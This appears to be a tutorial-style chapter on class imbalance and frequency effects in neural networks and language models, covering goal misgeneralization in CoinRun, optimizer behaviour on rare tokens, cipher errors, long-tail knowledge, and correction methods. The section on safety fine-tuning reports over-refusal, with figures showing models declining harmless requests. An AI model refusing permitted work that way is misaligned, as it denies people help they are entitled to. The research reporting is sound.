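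Learning to drive took about 50 cycles, or five minutes at about 4 miles per hour. At that rate, a buffer that always dropped its oldest examples would have lost every image of a curve after about 80 seconds of straight road. The version with rotated images protected its images of curves in another way, by replacing old examples with new ones that had a similar steering direction.

The trained network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road where it had not trained. This shows that the whole procedure worked, but Pomerleau does not report a comparison with networks trained without the shifted images or the buffer, so his account of what would happen without them is a well-founded prediction.

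Pomerleau reports a failure caused by a missing combination. He trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the opposite direction, where the ditch was on the left. When he examined the hidden units, he found only weak detectors for the road and a strong reliance on the position of the ditch. The training data had no examples with the ditch on the left to correct this reliance.

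In a better-known but doubtful story of the same kind, a network seemed to have learned to detect tanks in photographs, until researchers realised that it had learned something irrelevant, such as the time of day. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story's versions and concludes that it probably never happened. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version printed in 1992 that already calls it a legend.

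### A coin that was always at the end

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid obstacles on the way to a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, which is always at the far right.

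In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent never sees two of the four possible combinations: a coin away from the end, and an end without a coin. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" therefore earn exactly the same reward on every training level, and the training data do not determine which of them the agent should learn, however many levels it plays.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested them with coins in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they usually ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, so the failure came from the lack of training levels with the coin elsewhere.

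An agent that ignores coins will still touch some of them on its way. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often their agents would run into an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. This agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, so its success rate is hardly any evidence that it had learned to seek coins.

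Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent skipped the coin, and doing so in more levels reduced this further. Even at 2%, the agent had little incentive to seek the coin. If an agent that ignored coins still touched about 55% of the randomly placed ones, it would have missed the reward in less than 1% of all levels.

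The exceptions did not have to cover every position either. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins at random within the last 20% of each level during training, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

In Waterbirds, by contrast, networks still relied on the background when waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the data. Absolute numbers may explain part of the difference, since 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, while 1.2% of Waterbirds is only 56 images. Memorising a successful path through each of 2,000 levels may also be harder than memorising 56 labels. No experiment has compared these explanations directly.

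A few exceptions are not always enough, even for game-playing agents. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

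If two features always occur together in the training data, which one the network follows depends on the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in another maze where the target was always a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape, even though nothing in the reward had favoured colour.

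### What the agent's behaviour reveals about its goal

The CoinRun agent kept moving right, avoided obstacles and usually passed the coin. Several goals would produce this behaviour, including moving right, reaching the end of the level and touching the wall that stood next to the coin in training, so the observations don't establish which goal the agent had.

To distinguish between these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. An agent that was seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and continued to the right.

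They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. On 950 images, its estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, its estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall. The critic's estimates therefore fit the goal of reaching the wall, while the agent's actions fit the goal of moving right. The two parts were trained on the same levels but generalised differently, which makes it hard to assign a single goal to the whole system.

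The agent may have acted without a goal. Moving right nearly always preceded a reward in training, so the network may have learned to move right on most screens, with exceptions for obstacles. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how well an agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed set of responses. They applied it only to a small grid world, where it correctly separated an agent that went to the wrong place from one that had memorised a route, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. "Move right" is therefore the best-supported description of what the agent did in CoinRun, and any claim about its goal is an inference.

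## Frequency effects in language models

A language model is a classifier with far more classes than the networks described so far. Given the start of a text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and some recent models have more than 100,000 of them. To write a reply, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In training, the correct class is the token that came next, and the loss is cross-entropy. A model therefore minimizes its loss by outputting each token's true probability given the preceding text.

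Token frequencies form a long tail. The table shows how text would divide among 100,000 tokens if their frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly.

| Tokens by rank | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 2 to 100 | 34.6% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 19.0% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 19.0% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 19.0% |

The most common token is 100,000 times as frequent as the rarest but makes up only 8% of the text, so no token is in the majority. The 99,000 tokens outside the top 1,000 make up 38% of the text. A language model that never predicted them would be wrong at least 38% of the time, compared with 1% for a two-class network that ignores the minority class at a ratio of 99:1.

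For a language model, the optimal constant solution is to predict each token with a probability equal to its frequency in the text. An untrained model that gives each of 100,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5. If it learns the frequencies but still ignores the preceding text, its average loss falls to about 8.0. But its loss rises for every token below about rank 8,300, because each of those tokens makes up less than 1 in 100,000 of the text. These tokens are about 92% of the vocabulary but only a fifth of the text, and the loss for the rarest one reaches 14.0.

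### Why gradient descent learns rare words slowly

The Adam optimizer trains language models much faster than plain gradient descent, but the two often perform about equally well on images. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trace much of this difference to the long tail of rare tokens. They trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent on random batches barely reduced the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced it in every group.

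Their simplest explanation uses a model in which each token k has its own weight and its own loss. The total loss counts each token's loss in proportion to its frequency, π_k. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate α, the fraction of a weight's initial error that remains is

(1 − απ_k)^t

The learning rate cannot be much higher than 1/π₁, where π₁ is the frequency of the most common token, because larger steps would overshoot for that token. At a learning rate of 1/π₁, the most common token's weight is correct after one step. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, halving the error takes 7 steps for the 10th most common token, 693 for the 1,000th and about 69,000 for the 100,000th.

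Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, so a token's frequency doesn't affect the step size. With steps of 0.01, a weight that starts 1 unit from its best value halves its error in 50 steps, whether its token is common or rare. A fixed step may keep overshooting the best value by a small amount, but early progress on rare tokens is much faster than with gradient descent.

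The last layer of a language model has a weight vector for each token. Kunstner and colleagues analysed a model that consists of only this layer. Once the model predicts a token fairly well, the gradient for that token's weight vector and the curvature of the loss both become roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as a weight moves, and high curvature requires small steps. In gradient descent, the common tokens therefore keep the learning rate too low for the rare ones. Adam adjusts for the recent size of each weight's gradient, so the weights of rare tokens take relatively larger steps.

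This advantage depends on each class having weights that are affected mostly by its own examples. The two-class networks in which Adam failed to prevent the early drop in minority recall don't have such weights.

Kunstner and colleagues also prove how quickly the loss falls when every class has its own input unit. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the class's frequency and t is the training time. A class that is 1,000 times rarer therefore takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency. They acknowledge that this case favours sign descent and that gradient descent could solve it in one very large step.

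To test whether the long tail itself causes the gap, they added one to data that normally lack it:

- They combined the ten MNIST digits, with about 5,000 images each, with about 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new classes by copying digits and adding a "barcode" to one corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which contained half the images, while Adam made progress on both halves.
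- They trained a ResNet-18 on two selections of ImageNet photographs of similar size. Gradient descent and Adam performed similarly when the classes were equally common, but Adam did better when class frequencies followed Zipf's law.
- They trained a single layer of weights on random inputs that had no relation to the labels. The layer could still memorise the examples, and gradient descent memorised the rare classes more slowly than Adam did.

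The gap also appeared when each step used the full training set, so the random composition of small batches is not the main cause. Changing only the length of the gradient step helped less than using sign descent, which changes the step's direction. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved gradient descent, as the explanation predicts. But a long tail does not always slow learning. Gradient descent learns all examples at about the same speed if they are nearly orthogonal to one another, even within a class.

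These experiments mainly measured training loss. On GPT-2 Small, the loss on new text followed a similar pattern, but Kunstner and colleagues warn that fitting rare classes faster could lead to overfitting in other settings. They don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* found comparable delays for simplified optimizers, so it remains unclear whether imbalance is the only reason.

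### Likely answers on tasks with one correct answer

Even a model that has learned rare words may fail to produce them when another word seems more likely. A coded message has one correct decoding, so it should make no difference how often similar sentences occur in ordinary text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this with rot-13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode three sets of sentences:

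1. Likely sentences came from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
2. For less likely sentences, they replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
3. For unlikely sentences, they shuffled the words of the second set, leaving the first and last in place.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences correctly and 13% of unlikely ones. Its errors often replaced the correct words with more plausible ones. In a counting task, GPT-4 reported 30 letters in a list of 29, and 30 appears in text more often than 29.

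McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a model decoding a message can favour a common word over the correct one. The probability of a decoding given the coded message is proportional to the probability of the message given that decoding, multiplied by how common the decoding is in text. If the model applied the code perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong decoding, so the second would not matter. But a network's estimates are rarely exact. Suppose the model's estimate of the first factor is 20 times as high for the correct word as for a wrong one, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in that position. The model then gives the wrong word 5 times the probability of the correct one.

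The errors therefore have two causes. The model decodes the letters imprecisely, which is a failure to learn the task, and it then uses word frequencies to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Using frequencies this way would correct more errors than it causes on typical text, but it becomes harmful when the correct text is unusual.

GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly, so poor knowledge of spelling cannot explain the failures, even though models process tokens rather than letters. Input frequency affected accuracy less than output frequency did. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13 instead of decoding them, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones.

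Task frequency also matters. The next table compares GPT-4's accuracy on common tasks with its accuracy on rarer tasks of similar difficulty.

| Common task | Accuracy | Rarer task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of one letter | 82% | Decode a shift of two letters | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters of words | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse order | 32% |
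| Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit (× 9/5, + 32) | 33% | × 7/5, + 31 | 0% |

A comparison with sorting numbers supports the role of frequency. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order was mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (80% and 82% accuracy). Frequency explains the letter-shift results less neatly, because shifts of one and three letters gave higher accuracy than a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in that sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents.

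The models had to answer directly, without instructions to work step by step, so the results show which cases were harder for them but not how well they could do at best. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the study to five models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, adding Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and again found that frequency affected accuracy.

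### Whether reasoning removes the effect

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which should make its decoding more precise and reduce the effect of word frequencies. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. Both figures were well above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was larger, at 45 points compared with 38.

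o1-preview also tended to use more tokens in its reasoning when the correct answer was unlikely. Token counts can reveal a difference in difficulty even when accuracy does not. For example, the model formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

On most of the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare tasks. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy, so they gave the model lists in which every word began with the letter "i". It was substantially better at sorting these lists into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. They suggest that frequency could affect a reasoning model in two ways. The model may write likely text within each step, or it may favour a line of reasoning because its final answer looks plausible.

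*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) offers some support for the second possibility. It reports that the outputs of two later reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often expressed doubt about a decoding because it did not make sense in English. R1 still solved the decoding task, so these doubts did not always change the answer. In an encoding example, R1's intermediate steps were correct but its final answer was wrong. These observations of individual outputs do not measure how accuracy changes with the likelihood of the answer.

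Newer models make the effect harder to test because they make so few errors on short tasks. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly in 80.3% of 3,000 trials without reasoning and in 99.3% with a high level of reasoning, which leaves little room for a difference between likely and unlikely answers. The study did not vary how likely the answers were, so it does not show whether the preference for common answers has disappeared or is hidden by the low error rate. Telling these apart would require harder tasks, as with the lists of words that began with "i".

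### Facts that appear in few documents

A language model cannot work out a person's birth date by reasoning. It must have learned the date in pretraining, the long first stage in which it predicts general text, or find it in its input. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how many pretraining documents contained a fact by counting those that mentioned the people, places or things in both a question and its answer. Models answered more questions correctly when this count was higher.

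Kandpal and colleagues found a causal relationship as well as a correlation, according to *CoLoTa* (2025), a paper that introduces a dataset about rare entities. The correlation alone could have other causes. For example, questions about famous people might also be easier.

Larger models recalled more rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that 2022 models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about the rarest facts competitively. When each tenfold increase in size adds a fixed amount of accuracy, the required size grows exponentially with the accuracy gap. If each tenfold increase added 5 points, for example, closing a 30-point gap would take a model a million times larger.

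Retrieval was more promising. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input, so the model can read a fact instead of recalling it. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on the number of relevant pretraining documents. Retrieval does not remove the problem entirely, because the system must still find the right passage and the model must use it correctly.

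Rare knowledge can also cause errors in judging statements. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) classified statements as rare if a language model gave them a low probability. GPT-4's ability to identify incorrect statements was 21% lower on these than on likely statements, and the gap was larger for ChatGPT and Llama 2. A low probability could reflect unusual wording as well as unfamiliar facts, so the result is less direct evidence about the number of documents.

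*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Google researchers Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that scale has since improved average performance, but that models still fail persistently on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. It also says that researchers have not characterised these failures well. Most questions test common facts, so an average score can hide these failures, just as overall accuracy hides errors on a minority class.

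Reasoning should help less with recall than with ciphers, because it cannot supply a date the model never learned. It could still help when the answer follows from other facts the model knows. *CoLoTa* separates these abilities by asking questions that combine facts about rare entities with common sense, whereas the earlier studies it reviews mostly tested whether models had memorised facts.

### How the labels in a prompt shift the answer

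Frequencies can also affect a model after training, through the examples in its input. In few-shot prompting, a user gives the model several labelled inputs followed by a new one to classify, without changing the model's weights. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to give the label that was most frequent among the examples (majority label bias). It was also biased towards labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias) and answers that are common in general text (common token bias).

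To measure the combined effect of these biases, they replaced the new input with one that contained no evidence, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give each label the same probability. Their correction, contextual calibration, adjusts the model's answers until it does:

1. Run the prompt with "N/A" as the input and record the probability of each label.
2. Run it with the real input.
3. Divide each label's probability by the one recorded for "N/A", then rescale the results to add up to 1.

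For example, suppose a prompt contains three positive film reviews and one negative one. With "N/A" as the input, the model gives "positive" a probability of 70% and "negative" 30%. For a mildly critical review, it gives 60% and 40%. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the corrected probabilities are 39% and 61%, so the answer changes to "negative".

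The calculation is the same as removing a class prior from a classifier's outputs, except that the prior is estimated from the model's response to an empty question rather than by counting training labels. It also has the same limitation. If the four reviews were a random sample of those the model will classify, their labels would be some evidence of how common each opinion is, and the correction would discard it. But four examples are weak evidence, and people often choose examples to illustrate the task rather than to match real frequencies.

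A balanced set of examples would not remove every bias. *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning* (2023) found that the wording of a prompt could bias a model towards one label even when the prompt contained no examples. It corrected for this with the same division, using several kinds of empty input.

Later methods estimate the bias differently. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes one that replaces "N/A" with random words from texts of the same kind, and another, Batch Calibration, that estimates the bias for each class. The survey also describes a related preference in multiple-choice tests, where models favour certain option letters regardless of the options' content. This work dates mainly from 2021 to 2023 and does not establish how strongly current models still respond to the mix of labels in a prompt. A direct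 test could vary how many examples have each label while keeping the total number and order of examples as similar as possible.

### When fine-tuning contains many refusals

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of requests and suitable responses, including examples that teach it to refuse harmful requests. A model that learns to refuse too readily also rejects harmless requests, a problem researchers call over-refusal or exaggerated safety. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tests for this with requests that only look dangerous or private, such as one for Harry Potter's social security number, and gives an example of a model that refused a harmless translation request.

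*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) varied the number of safety examples added to ordinary fine-tuning data. People compared models trained with 500 and 2,000 of these examples to a model trained with none. The examples made responses safer without a large drop in general quality, and relatively few were needed. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones.

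Newer results suggest that the form of the response matters as well as the number of examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on safety examples whose responses were a plain refusal, an explanation of the problem without a refusal, or both. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the model answered on XSTest, a set of requests designed to look unsafe.

| Safety examples | Plain refusal | Explanation only | Both |
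|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

After training on 2,048 plain refusals, the model answered only 16% of the harmless requests. Refusals beyond the first 256 made it almost no safer, because by then it already complied with no more than 3% of harmful requests. With explanations alone, it complied with up to 6% of harmful requests after 256 examples and 3% or less after 1,024.

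This may be because refusals resemble one another much more than explanations do. Plain refusals all reinforce nearly the same response, just as regular verbs all reinforce the same ending. An explanation has to mention what is wrong with a particular request, so learning to write one should depend more on the request's content. The experiment is consistent with this account but does not test it directly. The model may also base refusals on spurious features, such as alarming words that appear in harmful fine-tuning requests but rarely in harmless ones.

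*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), by contrast, concludes that refusal examples are not the cause of over-refusal. It compared Bianchi and colleagues' method with one that uses a different loss function to discourage harmful responses. Under both methods, over-refusal was low early in training and increased as the models became safer.

The comparison supports only a weaker conclusion. If over-refusal appears without refusal examples, they are not necessary for it, but they could still make it worse. *Refuse without Refusal* tests this more directly by changing the response while keeping the number of safety examples the same. With 1,024 safety examples, the share of harmless requests answered was 24% after training on plain refusals and 71% after training on explanations. Both results could hold if any form of safety training causes some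 over-refusal and repeated refusals add to it.

### Share or absolute number

Adding refusals to a fixed set of ordinary examples raises both their number and their share, so these experiments cannot show which one matters. Pretraining allows a better comparison because larger models are usually trained on more text, so the same number of documents makes up a smaller share of the data.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many documents it takes to produce a particular behaviour in a model. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the number appeared to be about the same regardless of the model's size. If the behaviour depended on the documents' share of the training data, larger models trained on more text would have needed more of them. The absolute number of documents therefore seems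 to predict this kind of behaviour better than their share does.

This seems to conflict with the past tense network, which made errors on frequent irregular verbs when their share of the training set fell, and with Buda and colleagues' finding that share has its own effect. Competition between examples may explain the difference, because the new regular verbs pushed the same weights in the opposite direction from the irregular ones. If little of the other training text conflicts with a behaviour, adding more such text should do little to weaken the behaviour, and the number of documents that teach it should matter most.

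On this account, share of the training data should matter more for refusals, since many harmless requests resemble harmful ones but need a different response. The same result may not hold for broad behaviours either. *Alignment midtraining for animals* is about making models more compassionate towards animals, a general tendency that it says may need more data than a narrow one. But it argues that compassion conflicts less with ordinary fine-tuning than the behaviour in the October 2025 study, and it cites another experiment in which less than 1% of the training tokens significantly changed a model's behaviour.

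## Methods of correcting imbalance and what they cost

Developers can correct an imbalance by changing the training data, the loss, the logits or the weight given to each group. Several of these methods have the same effect on a fully trained network as making the classes equally common. Their effects differ when the network has few examples of the rare classes or has not finished learning from them.

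### Changing the training data

Resampling changes how often the training program draws examples of each class. An illustration that van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) give in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* starts with 100 minority and 1,900 majority examples:

- Random undersampling discards 1,800 majority examples, which leaves 100 in each class.
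- Random oversampling draws minority examples repeatedly until there are 1,900, so each appears 19 times on average.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) also brings the minority class up to 1,900, but the 1,800 extra examples are new points between existing ones.

To make a synthetic example, SMOTE takes a minority example and finds its nearest neighbours, usually five, within the minority class. It subtracts the example's features from those of one neighbour, multiplies the differences by a random number between 0 and 1, and adds the results to the example's features. Suppose a patient is 40 years old with a tumour 60 mm across, and one of her neighbours is 50 with a tumour 80 mm across. If the random number is 0.3, the synthetic patient is 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 43 years old and has a tumour 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 66 mm across.

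Undersampling discards 95% of the majority class in this illustration. Oversampling keeps every example but adds no information, and a large network may memorise the repeated examples. SMOTE adds variety by creating points between minority examples, but these points may lie in a region where majority examples are more common. Their values also need rounding for features that must be whole numbers. Applied to the pixels of photographs, SMOTE would superimpose one picture on another.

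### Changing the weights in the loss

Reweighting leaves the data alone and multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its class. The usual choice is the inverse of the class's frequency. The effect on a fully trained network follows from the average loss for an input that is positive in a fraction p of cases. With weights w₁ for positives and w₀ for negatives, that loss is

−w₁p ln y − w₀(1 − p) ln(1 − y)

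and it is lowest at

y = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

If each weight is 1 divided by the class prior, the weights cancel the priors that enter p through Bayes' rule, and the output is the posterior probability for equally common classes. In the blood-test example with 1% positives, a patient with x = 1 has a 6.9% probability of being positive. The weights are 1/0.01 = 100 for positives and 1/0.99 = 1.01 for negatives, so the output is (100 × 0.069)/(100 × 0.069 + 1.01 × 0.931), or 88%, the same as in a network trained on equal classes.

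A developer who uses these weights with a 50% threshold therefore assumes that the classes will be equally common when the network is deployed, or that a missed positive is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. If neither is true, the network will raise too many false alarms.

Cui and colleagues proposed a milder scheme that weights each class by the inverse of its "effective number" of examples, (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), where n is the class size and β is just below 1. This number grows more slowly than n, on the reasoning that each further example adds less new information. With β = 0.999, classes of 5,000 and 50 images have effective numbers of 993 and 49, so their weights differ by a factor of about 20, compared with 100 when weighting by inverse class size.

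Large weights can also make training unstable. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) tested Cui's weights on a version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Half the classes had 100 times as many images as the rest. The weights raised the error on balanced validation data from 61.5% with ordinary training to 78.7%. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 with the same ratio, they reduced it from 29.6% to 27.6%.

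### Why loss weights can lose their effect

A network that fits every training example does not have to trade errors on one class against errors on another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether loss weights still matter in that case. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other.

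Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. By the end, there was no clear relation between the two. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random starts. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the random variation.)

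They then made the classes unequal by removing images from one and reducing the weight of the other by the same factor. The network still assigned more test images to the larger class. Unlike changing a weight, removing images changes which examples the network has to separate.

The loss function explains why the effect fades. Let s be an example's score on the correct side. When s is large, its cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−s). Multiplying this by a weight w gives

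w × e^(−s) = e^(−(s − ln w))

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the score by ln 256, or about 5.5. In a network without a penalty on large weights, the scores keep growing as training continues, and a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less. In linear networks, the boundary approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which loss weights do not affect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of how weights affect gradient descent and generalisation.

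Weights still matter under several conditions:

- Training stops early. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.
- A penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation, stops the scores from growing. It restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the scores and restored none.
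- The network uses batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activities within each batch. This also preserved some of the effect in a ResNet, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.
- The loss falls more slowly than e^(−s). If it fell as 1/s, a weight of 256 would be equivalent to dividing the score by 256, and that would matter as much for large scores as for small ones.

Under the second condition, the strength of the correction depends on the penalty as well as the weights, so a developer who changes the penalty to reduce overfitting also changes the balance between the classes.

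Most practical training meets at least one of these conditions. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reviews the later theory and describes weights as affecting finite training through the margins and through the balance between the training and target distributions. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) reports that a new set of loss weights improved several existing methods on long-tailed CIFAR data.

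### Changing the logits

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from the balanced error, the average of the error rates on each class. The best prediction for this measure follows in three steps:

1. The balanced error counts every class equally, so the best answer is the class with the highest likelihood, p(x | class).
2. By Bayes' rule, that likelihood is proportional to the posterior probability divided by the class prior.
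3. The logit is the logarithm of the posterior probability, up to a constant. Dividing by the prior therefore means subtracting its logarithm from the logit.

The after-training form of logit adjustment trains the network in the ordinary way and then predicts the class with the highest value of

logit − τ × ln(class prior)

With τ = 1, this is the prior-shift rule with equal new priors, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that it is an old technique. The factor τ allows for inaccurate probabilities. For instance, if a network's logits are all twice as large as they should be, τ must be 2 for the correction to have its full effect.

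The training form of logit adjustment adds τ × ln(class prior) to each logit inside the loss and leaves it out when the network is used. The adjusted logits learn the ordinary posterior probabilities, and since the added term already supplies the class prior, the network's own logits only have to represent the evidence. With two classes at 99:1 and τ = 1, the loss on a minority example is ln(1 + 99e^(−s)), where s is the network's logit for the correct class minus its logit for the other class. The table compares this loss with ordinary cross-entropy and with cross-entropy multiplied by 99.

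| Lead of the correct logit | Ordinary loss | Multiplied by 99 | Logit-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.0 | 496 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 69 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

For badly misclassified examples, the weighted loss is very large and its slope approaches 99, which helps explain why large weights destabilise training. The slope of the logit-adjusted loss never exceeds 1. The two losses are nearly the same for examples that the network classifies with confidence. Menon and colleagues criticise reweighting because it has little effect once a network separates the training data, but by this calculation their own loss should also lose its effect if the scores grow without limit.

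### Larger margins for rare classes

Cao and colleagues chose a different adjustment, based on how well a network will classify new examples. The margin of a class, γ, is the smallest lead of the correct logit among its training examples. For two classes of sizes n₁ and n₂, their bound on the balanced error is proportional to

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

if one leaves out smaller terms. Moving the boundary towards one class increases the other's margin by the same amount, so γ₁ + γ₂ is fixed. The sum is then smallest when γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂, which makes each margin proportional to 1/n^(1/4). A class with 50 images should have a margin 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, times as large as a class with 5,000.

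The LDAM (label-distribution-aware margin) loss subtracts a margin of this size from the correct logit before computing cross-entropy. It also scales the features and weight vectors to a length of 1, so that the network cannot meet the margin simply by making all its logits larger.

The LDAM margin depends only on the correct class, while the margin in logit adjustment also depends on the class it is compared with. Suppose one class has 5,000 images and two others have 50 each. When the correct class is rare, logit adjustment requires a margin of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 over the common class and none over the other rare class. LDAM requires the same large margin over both.

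The theories behind logit adjustment and LDAM apply to different situations. Menon and colleagues prove that the logit-adjusted loss leads to the lowest balanced error with unlimited data, even when classes overlap, and that LDAM's loss does not in general. Cao and colleagues' bound for LDAM applies to limited data that the network separates perfectly. In a test with two overlapping classes, 5% positives and 10,000 training examples, logit adjustment came close to the best possible boundary and an LDAM-style loss did not.

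The differences are smaller on photographs. The table shows the balanced error on test data. Menon and colleagues averaged the results for their own methods over five runs, and some of the figures for other methods come from earlier papers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
| LDAM-style margins | 26.7% | 60.4% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
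| Weight vectors rescaled, best setting | 21.5% | 58.8% | 49.4% | 34.1% |
| Logits adjusted after training, τ = 1 | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
| Logits adjusted after training, best τ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Logits adjusted in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

The two "best setting" rows use the most favourable value of a tuning parameter, which gives them an advantage. Adding both kinds of margin lowered the error on iNaturalist to 31.6% but raised it on ImageNet-LT to 51.3%, so neither the separate methods nor their combination is best on every dataset.

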